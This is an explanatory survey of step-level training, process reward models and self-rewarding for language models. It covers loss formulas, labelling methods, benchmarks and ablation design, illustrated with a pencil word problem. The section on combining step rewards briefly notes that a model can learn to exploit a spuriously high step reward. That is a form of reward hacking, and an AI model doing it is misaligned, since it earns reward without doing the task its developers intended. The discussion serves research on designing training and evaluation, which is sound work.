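# Step-Level Training, Process Reward Models and Self-Rewarding in Language Model Alignment

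## What is being compared?

Step-level training scores each step of a language model's written reasoning, whereas more common methods score only the finished response. The scores can come from a process reward model, which is a second model that grades steps, or from the model being trained, which researchers call self-rewarding. Most experiments on both are in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and a smaller number are in safety training. Methods that score steps often change the source of the scores too, and when a method that makes both changes gets a better result, it is unclear which change helped.

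A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It tends to do better on multi-step problems when it writes out the intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. After training a model on a large body of text, developers usually train it further on feedback. They turn a judgement of its output into a number, called the reward, and adjust the model so that high-reward output becomes more likely.

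### One wrong solution, two kinds of reward

Pencils come in packs of three at 2 dollars a pack. Maya buys 12 pencils and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? Suppose a model writes:

- Step 1: 12 ÷ 3 = 4, so Maya buys 4 packs.
- Step 2: 4 × 2 = 6, so she pays 6 dollars.
- Step 3: 20 − 6 = 14, so she gets 14 dollars back.

The right answer is 12 dollars. An outcome reward is one score for the whole response, usually based on its final answer, so this response earns 0. A process reward is a score for an individual step. Here, Step 1 earns 1 and Step 2 earns 0. Step 3 is hard to score because its subtraction is correct but uses a wrong number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study based on 800,000 human step labels, avoided this problem by supervising only up to the first mistake. With this rule, the two kinds of supervision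 give the same information about a correct solution, but step labels also identify the first mistake in an incorrect one.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused a good or bad result, and a reward of 0 doesn't help with it. An outcome reward can also mislead. If the model had gone on to write 20 − 6 = 12, its two errors would have cancelled and the response would have earned 1. But outcome rewards in mathematics are easy to compute, since a program only has to compare two numbers. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper on inspecting multi-stage work, treats step labels as the gold standard for credit assignment but acknowledges that they require an expert to read every step or a formal verifier to check every inference.

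### From a score to a change in the model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from preference pairs. A pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as better; a correct solution to the pencil problem and the faulty one above would do. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without building a separate reward model. For whole responses the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

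$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the model being trained, which has parameters $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before this training began. The positive number $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

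The term $\Delta(y)$ compares a response's current probability with its probability under the reference, and is positive if training has made the response more likely. Training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The formula doesn't identify where the rejected response went wrong, so training lowers the probability of the sound Step 1 of the pencil solution along with Step 2, unless the preferred response begins with exactly the same words, in which case the two effects on that opening cancel. Step-level DPO uses the same formula, but replaces $y_w$ and $y_l$ with single steps and adds the earlier steps to the prompt.

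Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a form of reinforcement learning: the model generates fresh responses during training and learns from the rewards they earn. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses. Response $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

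where mean is the average reward in the group and std the standard deviation. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable, those with a negative one less so. Say the model answers the pencil problem four times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response carries the same advantage, which means that the correct Step 1 of the faulty solution gets −0.58 too.

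If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on the update. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the probability of this for right-or-wrong rewards as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a single response is right and $G$ is the group size. On a hard problem with $p = 0.05$ and groups of eight, this happens in about two groups in three.

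*DeepSeekMath* also contains a version of GRPO for process rewards. It normalises the step scores across all steps of all responses in a group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. If the three steps of the faulty solution had normalised scores of +1, −1 and −1, their advantages would be −1, −2 and −1. Step 2, which contains the mistake, gets the largest penalty, but step 1 is also penalised because of the steps that follow it, so even this version does not isolate the error completely.

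### Three separate choices

Step-level training is named for the size of the unit it scores, but the line between step-level and outcome-level training is less sharp than the names suggest. *The Critical Horizon* defines supervision with a label every $k$ steps. At $k = 1$ nearly every step has a label, and once $k$ reaches the length of the solution, only the outcome has one. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with only outcome rewards already does some step-level scoring, because responses in a group often begin with the same words. Suppose the one right response to the pencil problem and one of the wrong ones share an identical Step 1. That step receives +1.73 from the right response and −0.58 from the wrong one, an average of +0.58. The wrong response receives its full −0.58 only where the two differ. Sullivan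 and Koller found that such overlaps are common in real training runs.

A method can also score individual steps but train on whole responses. Agrawal and colleagues describe two common approaches, which use either the minimum or the product of the step scores as the reward for the response. If a process reward model rated the pencil solution's steps 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the minimum would be 0.1 and the product 0.045. Either way, the training algorithm receives a single number and no information about which step was wrong.

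Methods also differ in where the score comes from. It can come from people, a program that checks the answer, a separate model, or, in self-rewarding, the model being trained. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write several whole responses to a prompt and rate each out of five, then trained it by DPO on the best and worst. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied self-rewarding to individual steps. The model compares candidates for the next step of a solution, and the best and worst form the training pair. *STAIR* (2025) combines self-rewarding with stepwise preference training for safety.

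A separate scorer can be trained without outside supervision. For example, a developer could train a process reward model on scores that the original model gave its own steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists a class of process reward models that learn without explicit step labels, either by self-supervision or from outcomes.

The last difference is when the scorer is used. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* divides the uses of these models into reinforcement learning and selection at test time, when the model answering questions is no longer learning. The simplest form of selection is best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one that the scorer ranks highest. Lightman and colleagues evaluated their reward models only in this way and deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions. Their results therefore measure how well a scorer picks among finished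 solutions, but not how well a model learns from that scorer.

The three choices combine fairly freely:

| Method | Unit | Source of the score | Time of use | In brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues (DPO) | Response | Human labels | Training | Trains directly on people's preferences between two responses |
| Lightman and colleagues | Step | Separate model trained on human labels | Test time | Multiplies step scores to pick one solution out of many |
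| Yuan and colleagues | Response | The model itself | Training | Pairs the responses it rated highest and lowest |
| Zhang and colleagues | Step | The model itself | Training and test time | Compares candidate next steps two at a time |
| *STAIR* | Step | The model itself | Training | Searches through safety reasoning and trains on stepwise preferences |
| Agrawal and colleagues (VeriGate) | Response, or step when every answer is wrong | Answer checker, then a separate model | Training | Uses step scores only where the checker fails every response |

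### What a fair test holds fixed

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. Everything else must stay the same, but in this field changing the unit tends to change the data or the judge too.

Lightman and colleagues had this problem in their large-scale comparison, where the reward model trained on outcomes had about ten times as much data as the one trained on steps, and the two training sets did not overlap. They then ran a cleaner test with smaller models, sampling up to 200 solutions per problem and training several series of reward models on identical solutions, with their large process reward model supplying the labels. Replacing its step labels with whole-solution labels from the same model changed only the unit, and the resulting reward models were clearly worse at every dataset size. Replacing those whole-solution labels with an answer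 checker's changed only the source, and made the reward models worse still. Both the unit and the source mattered, at least for picking solutions at test time.

Few comparisons of training methods are this tidy. Zhang and colleagues set their step-level method against whole-response self-rewarding, but the baseline rates each solution with a score while their own method compares steps in pairs, and the two start from models that learned to judge from different data. Judging quality alone could account for part of the gap. When they tested GPT-4o as a judge, its agreement with people was 0.88 for pairwise comparison of steps and 0.32 for scoring whole solutions. (That test changes the unit and the format together as well.)

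*ScalePRM* (2025) compares several ways of feeding the output of a single process reward model into reinforcement learning. The best scheme for using the model's step scores averaged 44.0% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for a scheme that used only its verdict on the whole response. Another scheme, which blended step scores with the verdict, scored lowest. The effect of adding step scores evidently depends on how they are used, so an ablation has to specify the method.

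A process reward may use data that the outcome reward doesn't. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model with GRPO on grade-school word problems, keeping the training settings and number of samples the same throughout. The model reached 63.7% accuracy with process rewards and 53.8% with outcome rewards. But their process reward matches each step against a written reference solution, while the outcome reward uses only the final number. The process reward also averages the matches into one score for the response (the pencil solution would get a third), so no step receives individual credit. I would attribute the ten-point difference mainly to the reference solutions.

 

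The logic of a solution is worth measuring as well as its accuracy. In the same study, 22% of the process-trained model's solutions to a sample of 45 questions were logically well formed, compared with 40% of the outcome-trained model's.

The number of samples matters because a GRPO advantage depends entirely on the other responses in the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, gives this as the reason that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older algorithms. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and Palandye and colleagues used five. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, then by the formula above about three quarters of groups of five give no signal, compared with only about 4% of groups of 64. Step scores that help with small groups may therefore add little with large ones. Sampling by steps also changes how many training pairs the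 same amount of text yields. Zhang and colleagues draw six candidates for each step, so an eight-step solution can give eight preference pairs, whereas pairing the best and worst of six whole responses gives one.

An experimenter can test whether it matters when a scorer is used by applying the same scorer either during training or at test time. Zhang and colleagues come close to doing this with their 72-billion-parameter model, which averaged 55.9% on six benchmarks before any self-rewarding rounds. The average rose to 58.2% when the model chose among six candidates at every step, to 60.6% after three rounds of training with no selection at test time, and to 62.4% with both. Selection multiplies the computation for every question the model answers, whereas the training is done only once.

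Compute is the hardest of these to equalise. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divide the compute used in a GRPO run into generating responses, updating the model and computing rewards. Computing rewards takes negligible compute with an answer checker, but a process reward model uses enough to leave less for the other two when the total is fixed. In their runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best result with a real process reward model was 71.4% on 500 test problems and the best with a plain answer check was 70.8%, a difference of three problems. They used one model family and few repeat runs, so the near-tie is weak evidence in either direction. They recommend that papers report how a run divided its compute as well as the total, since two runs with the same total may have provided quite different amounts of practice and feedback.

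## How is a process reward model built, and what does it add?

A process reward model is usually an ordinary language model that developers have retrained to output a score after each step. The retraining is routine, but step labels are hard to get, and the kind of label determines what the scores mean. In 2023, process reward models were much better than outcome-trained ones at picking correct answers. In one 2025 comparison of same-sized models, that advantage had almost disappeared, although the process reward model was still far better at finding mistakes.

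Lightman and colleagues trained their model to predict a single token after each step, marking it positive, negative or neutral, so one pass over a solution scores all its steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team replaced the output layer with a small network that returns a number (*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). Much of the evidence below comes from their experiments.

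Write $s_t$ for the score of step $t$, read as the probability that the step is correct, and suppose that the first mistake is at step $j$. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which is to maximise

$$\log(1 - s_j) + \sum_{t<j} \log s_t$$

For the pencil solution, whose Step 2 is wrong, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on the first two steps give log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.1), close to the maximum of zero. The formula doesn't include Step 3. If a solution has no mistakes, the term for the wrong step drops out and the sum covers every step.

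### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues hired people to label the steps in a GPT-4 model's solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition-style school problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They could see the final answer but not a worked solution, because that might have biased them towards one route. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a set of 30 questions. The project collected about 1.09 million labels. About 800,000 passed the quality checks and form the PRM800K dataset, which covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

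A reward model learns little from a label on an obvious mistake, so the team mostly showed labellers solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current process reward model rated highly. The model must have missed at least one mistake in each of these. In a simulation with a large process reward model standing in for the labellers, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random sampling. It also skewed PRM800K toward wrong answers, and only 14% of its solutions end correctly.

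In the main test, the GPT-4 model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and the process reward model picked one per problem, choosing a correct solution 78.2% of the time. It beat both the outcome-trained model and majority voting (taking the most common final answer) at every sample size, and its lead grew as the number of samples increased. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. These figures mix several effects, but the process reward model also did better in the controlled comparison on identical solutions.

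Lightman and colleagues explain the result by credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning where a solution failed is much more informative than learning only that it failed. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found the two kinds of supervision about equally effective on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, because in their own data a small amount of process supervision worked about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

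These results are from 2023 and used a generator that now looks weak. *ScalePRM* reports that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, solves 90.0% of the same 500 problems in a single attempt, which leaves much less room for a scorer to improve accuracy.

### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with sampling. A language model called the completer finishes the solution several times from a given step. The step's soft label is the fraction of these rollouts that reach the known right answer, while its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 if none does.

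Suppose a completer continues the pencil solution from the end of Step 2, where the model wrote 4 × 2 = 6. In two of eight rollouts, it corrects the 6 to 8 and answers 12 dollars. The soft label for Step 2 is 2/8 = 0.25, and the hard label is 1.

Eight samples give a rough estimate. The standard error of that 0.25 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{8}} \approx 0.15$$

and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.59. Halving the standard error would take 32 rollouts. Hard labels have a different weakness. On a difficult problem a completer might succeed only one time in twenty even from a perfectly sound step. All eight rollouts then fail with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, so the sound step usually gets a 0. Running more rollouts helps with this, but it also gives each faulty step more chances to reach the right answer by luck or repair.

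Wang and colleagues saw the second effect when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, 86% of the hard labels were correct, and this share fell as the number of rollouts rose. For their training data of about 440,000 solutions, they used a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight rollouts per step.

Labelling a ten-step solution this way takes 80 rollouts. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for labels of this kind at 38.8 times what it takes to train an outcome reward model. One way to reduce the compute is to look only for the first mistake. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, does this by binary search. It tests a step in the middle,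 then moves to the later half if rollouts still succeed and to the earlier half if they don't. Ten steps then need at most four tests, or 32 rollouts. This method assumes that rollouts stop succeeding once a solution has gone wrong. In the pencil example they don't, so the search would miss Step 2.

### Correct, or still recoverable?

A step score can mean that the step is correct or that the right answer is still reachable from it. Human labels measure correctness, while rollouts measure reachability, which reinforcement learning researchers call a value. The two measures disagree when a completer repairs a wrong step, as in the pencil example, or when a problem is too hard for the completer to finish even from a sound step. Reachability also depends on the completer, so the same step may get different labels from different completers, even though a step like 4 × 2 = 6 is always wrong.

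*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the first meaning. It has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems from four datasets ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH). A scorer has to locate the first wrong step or report that every step is correct. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics set the answer key, and three of up to five had to agree on each solution. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts did not agree, so the test lacks the most debatable cases.

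The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with a mistake and one on solutions without, so a scorer that approves everything gets a low score. One model in the Qwen team's experiments, trained on the original Math-Shepherd data, accepted 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located the mistake in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. Its F1 is 7.7, whereas the ordinary average of the two accuracies is 49.5.

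The Qwen team used this test to compare sources of labels. They labeled the same 860,000 training samples twice, once using rollouts and once using a 72-billion-parameter model as a judge. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on each set, so only the labels differed between the two. They trained a third model on PRM800K, a smaller dataset with different solutions.

| Source of labels | Training samples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets | Best-of-8 accuracy |
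|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels did best on grade-school problems and by far the worst on Olympiad problems, roughly as expected if the labels fail where the model completing the solutions fails. Human labels did better on average with less than a third of the data, though the solutions being labelled also differed.

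### What best-of-N misses

In the table's last column, the three models rank in the opposite order to their average F1, though they differ by only a point and majority voting, at 66.2%, beat all three. A plausible cause of the reversal is that best-of-N testing checks only final answers, and a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems contain a wrong step. A model that correctly marks such solutions down may therefore do worse in a best-of-N test.

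Most process reward models of the time didn't mark down solutions that had a wrong step but a right answer. ProcessBench has 521 such solutions. The Qwen team ran seven models from other groups on them, and none found the mistake in more than 28% of cases, averaged over the benchmark's four datasets.

This may also explain an apparent contradiction. Wang and colleagues reported that their rollout labels beat PRM800K on MATH, but they measured this by reranking. They themselves suggested that their labels did better because they had four times as much data and because the PRM800K solutions came from GPT-4, whose mistakes may differ from those of the LLaMA models they were scoring.

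The Qwen team's remedy was to keep a training sample only when the rollouts and the judge placed the first mistake at the same step. About 40% of the samples passed, and a model trained on those alone matched one trained on all of the judge's labels. In a larger run, hard labels clearly beat soft ones after this filtering. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) instead uses the rollout fraction directly as a soft label, on the grounds that it preserves information about uncertainty. For finding mistakes, the Qwen result is more convincing, because a soft label of 0.25 on a sound step teaches the model to distrust sound steps on hard problems.

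The finished 72-billion-parameter process reward model reached an average F1 of 78.3 at locating errors, compared with 38.9 for an outcome reward model of the same size from the same laboratory. When each model was used to pick among eight solutions, the results were nearly level, at 69.3% for the process model and 68.9% for the outcome model. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models weren't a matched pair and the outcome model was never trained to locate errors. But it suggests that, with a strong generator and few samples, step scores help much more with checking reasoning than with choosing an answer.

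### Step rewards from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues found a way to get step scores without labelling any steps. They train an outcome reward model in an unusual form. Its score for a whole response $y$ is $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the same log-ratio that appears in DPO. A language model assigns a probability to each token in turn, so this score splits into one piece per token, and adding up the pieces within a step gives a reward for the step:

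$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \in \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. Suppose training on right and wrong solutions has made Step 2, "4 × 2 = 6", one-tenth as probable as it is under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan, Li and colleagues used, Step 2 gets a reward of 0.05 × log 0.1, or about −0.12.

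The reason to expect these pieces to mean anything is a short piece of algebra. Let $q_t$ be the sum of the rewards for the first $t$ steps. Then

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model could finish the solution from step $t$. (Averaging the probability ratio over the reference model's own continuations leaves only the ratio for the steps already written, because the trained model's probabilities for the continuations add up to one.) So $q_t$ is a kind of average score over possible endings, obtained without sampling any of them. For a given outcome score, a large $\beta$ brings it close to the plain mean, which is what a soft rollout label estimates, and a small $\beta$ brings it close to the best ending, which is what a hard label estimates.

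An implicit reward measures reachability. The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, so whether $q_t$ tracks anything useful depends on how well the outcome training worked and how well it generalizes to partial solutions.

Yuan, Li and colleagues trained implicit models on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each and tested them by best-of-N on MATH. The models beat the team's reimplementation of Math-Shepherd with a small fraction of the compute. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training brought no further improvement. This is surprising if step labels carry information that outcomes don't, but that information may not show up in a reranking test like best-of-N. The Qwen team later tested two implicit models on ProcessBench, where their average F1 scores were 31.2 and 31.3, against 56.5 for the model trained on human labels.

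More recent work also suggests that step labels still matter for locating errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with large-scale step supervision had the best overall result on ProcessBench, while a model trained on pseudo-labels instead of real step labels had a very low F1.

### Labels from written critiques

A language model can also label steps by reading them, as the judge did in the Qwen experiments. Some process reward models write a reason before judging each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* calls these models generative, and calls those that only output a score discriminative.

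*ScalePRM* labels solution steps as correct or incorrect without using the right answer to any problem. A 14-billion-parameter model writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a 32-billion-parameter verifier checks every solution 16 times. A majority vote across the 16 checks decides whether each step is correct, and the method keeps one written check that agrees with the vote on every step. A 14-billion-parameter model then trains on the results.

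This model reached an F1 of 67.5. It reached 63.9 with one check per solution instead of 16, and 66.4 with one check by a verifier that could see the right answer. *ScalePRM* attributes the last result to anchoring, in which a verifier that knows the answer tends to approve flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and to reject sound steps in solutions that don't. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves. The votes matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for single checks.

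Most of the gain seems to come from the vote. A version that wrote out its reasons scored lower, at 65.7, although it worked better as a reward in reinforcement learning. The larger verifier isn't essential either, since voting still raised the score from 61.8 to 65.1 with a 14-billion-parameter one. However, voting can't remove mistakes that the verifier makes every time, so doing without ground truth only works where the verifier is right more often than not.

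### Putting the scores to use

The simplest use of a process reward model is to rerank finished solutions, which requires combining each solution's step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the chance that the whole solution is correct. But multiplying penalises longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this. In their test, the choice made little difference, as accuracy was 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

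It matters more for scores that measure reachability. Each of those already takes account of the steps before it, so multiplying them counts the same doubt several times. Consider two solutions to a hard problem:

- Solution A has scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0.
- Solution B has scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5.

B ranks higher by minimum score, because A's first step left more of the problem to solve or had unlucky rollouts. A ranks higher by last score, because by then it has almost reached the answer. The Qwen team found that the last score worked significantly better for models trained on rollouts, while the product and minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or judges. The team also notes a drawback of the last score, which is that a model that ranks solutions this way is acting as an outcome reward model. Some models tend toward this even when the minimum is used.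 In four of the public models the team examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses.

Guided search uses the scorer before the solution is finished. The model proposes several candidates for the next step, the scorer ranks them, and the model continues from the best. With four candidates at each of eight steps, the model writes as much text as four complete solutions, but it can abandon a bad step immediately. Generation has to pause at every step for scoring, and a search that keeps only one branch can't undo a poor choice. Reachability is arguably the better score here, since the goal is to continue from the unfinished solution most likely to reach a correct answer.

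The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, and compared a reward after every step with a single reward at the end. Both rewards came from trained models of the same size.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
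| PPO with an outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with Math-Shepherd step rewards | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step rewards added about two points on each test. The experiment changed both the unit being scored and the source of its labels, because the outcome model learned from checked answers and Math-Shepherd learned from rollouts. The comparison also lacks a run that uses a check of the final answer as the reward, which is now the usual baseline.

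A reward model that isn't updated can become less useful as the model it trains improves. Before reinforcement learning, using Math-Shepherd to pick among the Mistral model's solutions to MATH problems gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. Afterwards, Math-Shepherd did worse than majority voting, with 41.1% accuracy compared with 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved Mistral model.

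Cui and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* by retraining the reward model throughout training. Their method, PRIME, uses the implicit reward, which needs only outcome labels. In each round, the model writes several responses to a problem, a checker marks the final answers, and the implicit reward model trains on those marks. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, PRIME then adds the token-level rewards to the outcome reward and compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

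Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, PRIME improved the average on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the supervised fine-tuned version. Plain reinforcement learning on outcomes would have produced some of that gain, so the figure doesn't measure what the implicit reward contributes. *ScalePRM* reports 43.6% for PRIME on six benchmarks and 43.9% for its own outcome-only run, but it took the PRIME figure from the original paper and trained its own model on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the implicit reward's effect either.

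Designers must also choose how to combine step rewards into credit for each step. The usual method, as in *DeepSeekMath*, adds a step's reward to those of all later steps. One spuriously high reward can then inflate the credit of the steps before it, and the model can learn to exploit this. PURE, another method in the same survey, gives every step up to and including the worst one the minimum reward, and gives later steps nothing. With rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the pencil solution's steps would get 1.5, 0.6 and 0.5 under the sum (without discounting) and 0.1, 0.1 and 0 under PURE. The sum gives the mistaken Step 2 more credit than Step 3, which only carried the wrong number forward.

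### What it costs

Human labels are the most expensive per step, but other developers can reuse them, as the Qwen team did with PRM800K. Rollouts use compute instead of annotators, which Wang and colleagues judged to be much cheaper, but rollouts require problems with known answers.

Using the scorer also takes computation and memory. In reranking, it adds little computation because it reads each solution in one pass. Most of the computation goes into writing the solutions, especially if the generator is the larger model. In reinforcement learning, the scorer has to share memory with the model being trained. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter scorer take 14 gigabytes, and those of a 72-billion-parameter scorer take 144 gigabytes. PRIME needs more memory for a scorer of the same size because it also trains the scorer.

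Implicit rewards also require a reference model, which doubles the computation needed for scoring. Yuan, Li and colleagues found that they could omit the reference model with little or no loss of accuracy if the scorer started from a model that had already undergone preference training, such as Llama-3.1-Instruct.

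## How does a model reward its own outputs, and how well does that work?

A model can reward its own outputs by grading them when prompted, by checking which answer it gives most often, or by measuring how confident it was as it wrote. All three have produced gains in experiments. Self-grading works only if the model recognises good outputs more reliably than it produces them. This often isn't the case for small models or factual questions, and the advantage tends to run out within a few rounds of training. These methods all score whole responses, so comparing them mostly tests where the score should come from, not whether to score individual steps or whole responses.

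### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and trained it on a small amount of data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people ranked the responses. They used 3,200 top-ranked responses to teach the model to answer and another 1,630 examples to teach it to judge. Open Assistant has no written judgements, so the team had a model write a short justification and a score out of five for each response. They kept the results only if the scores matched the human ranking, so human preferences shaped the judge before self-rewarding began.

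Training on both sets produced the first model, M1. Each later round has five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the original ones.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response three times, following instructions that award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The average is the reward.
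4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the current model on these pairs, which gives the next model.

The model M1 produced 3,964 preference pairs for training its successor, M2, which then produced 6,942 for training M3. A conventional reward model stays frozen during training, but here the same model writes and scores the responses, so its scoring changes with each round of training.

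| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of two responses | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Average response length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare responses to 805 prompts. Language models tend to favour long responses, however, so the extra length of the later models' responses may explain part of the gain. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models.

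The model also became a slightly better judge. A version trained only to answer agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Adding judging examples derived from human rankings raised agreement by 13.6 points, while the two rounds of self-rewarding raised it by only 3.0 more. The main results don't include a run that kept M1 as the judge in both rounds, which would have tested whether the improved judge helped M3.

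Self-rewarding training improved mathematics only slightly. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks responses out of ten, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, compared with a rise from 8.55 to 9.10 for the other categories. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the Open Assistant prompts, few of which involve reasoning. The scoring instructions may also contribute, since none of the five criteria explicitly covers whether the answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues applied self-judging to individual steps to address this weakness.

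### Can a model judge better than it writes?

Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. A model that often gets the pencil problem wrong might still mark "4 × 2 = 6" as an error when asked to check it. If it can do this reliably, the responses it marks as correct will be better than its average response, and training on them should improve the model.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap and define it as

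$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that writes responses, $g$ is the model that judges them, and $J$ is average accuracy. The judge gives each response a score $\hat{u}_g$, and $w$ turns the score into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The writer's output after this weighting is $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$. In self-rewarding, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

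Suppose that 40% of a model's responses are right, and that among those it rates eight out of ten or higher, 55% are right. The gap is 15 points. Because a model that is already 99% accurate can't have a gap above one point, Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible. If the example covers a single prompt, its relative gap is 15/60, or 0.25.

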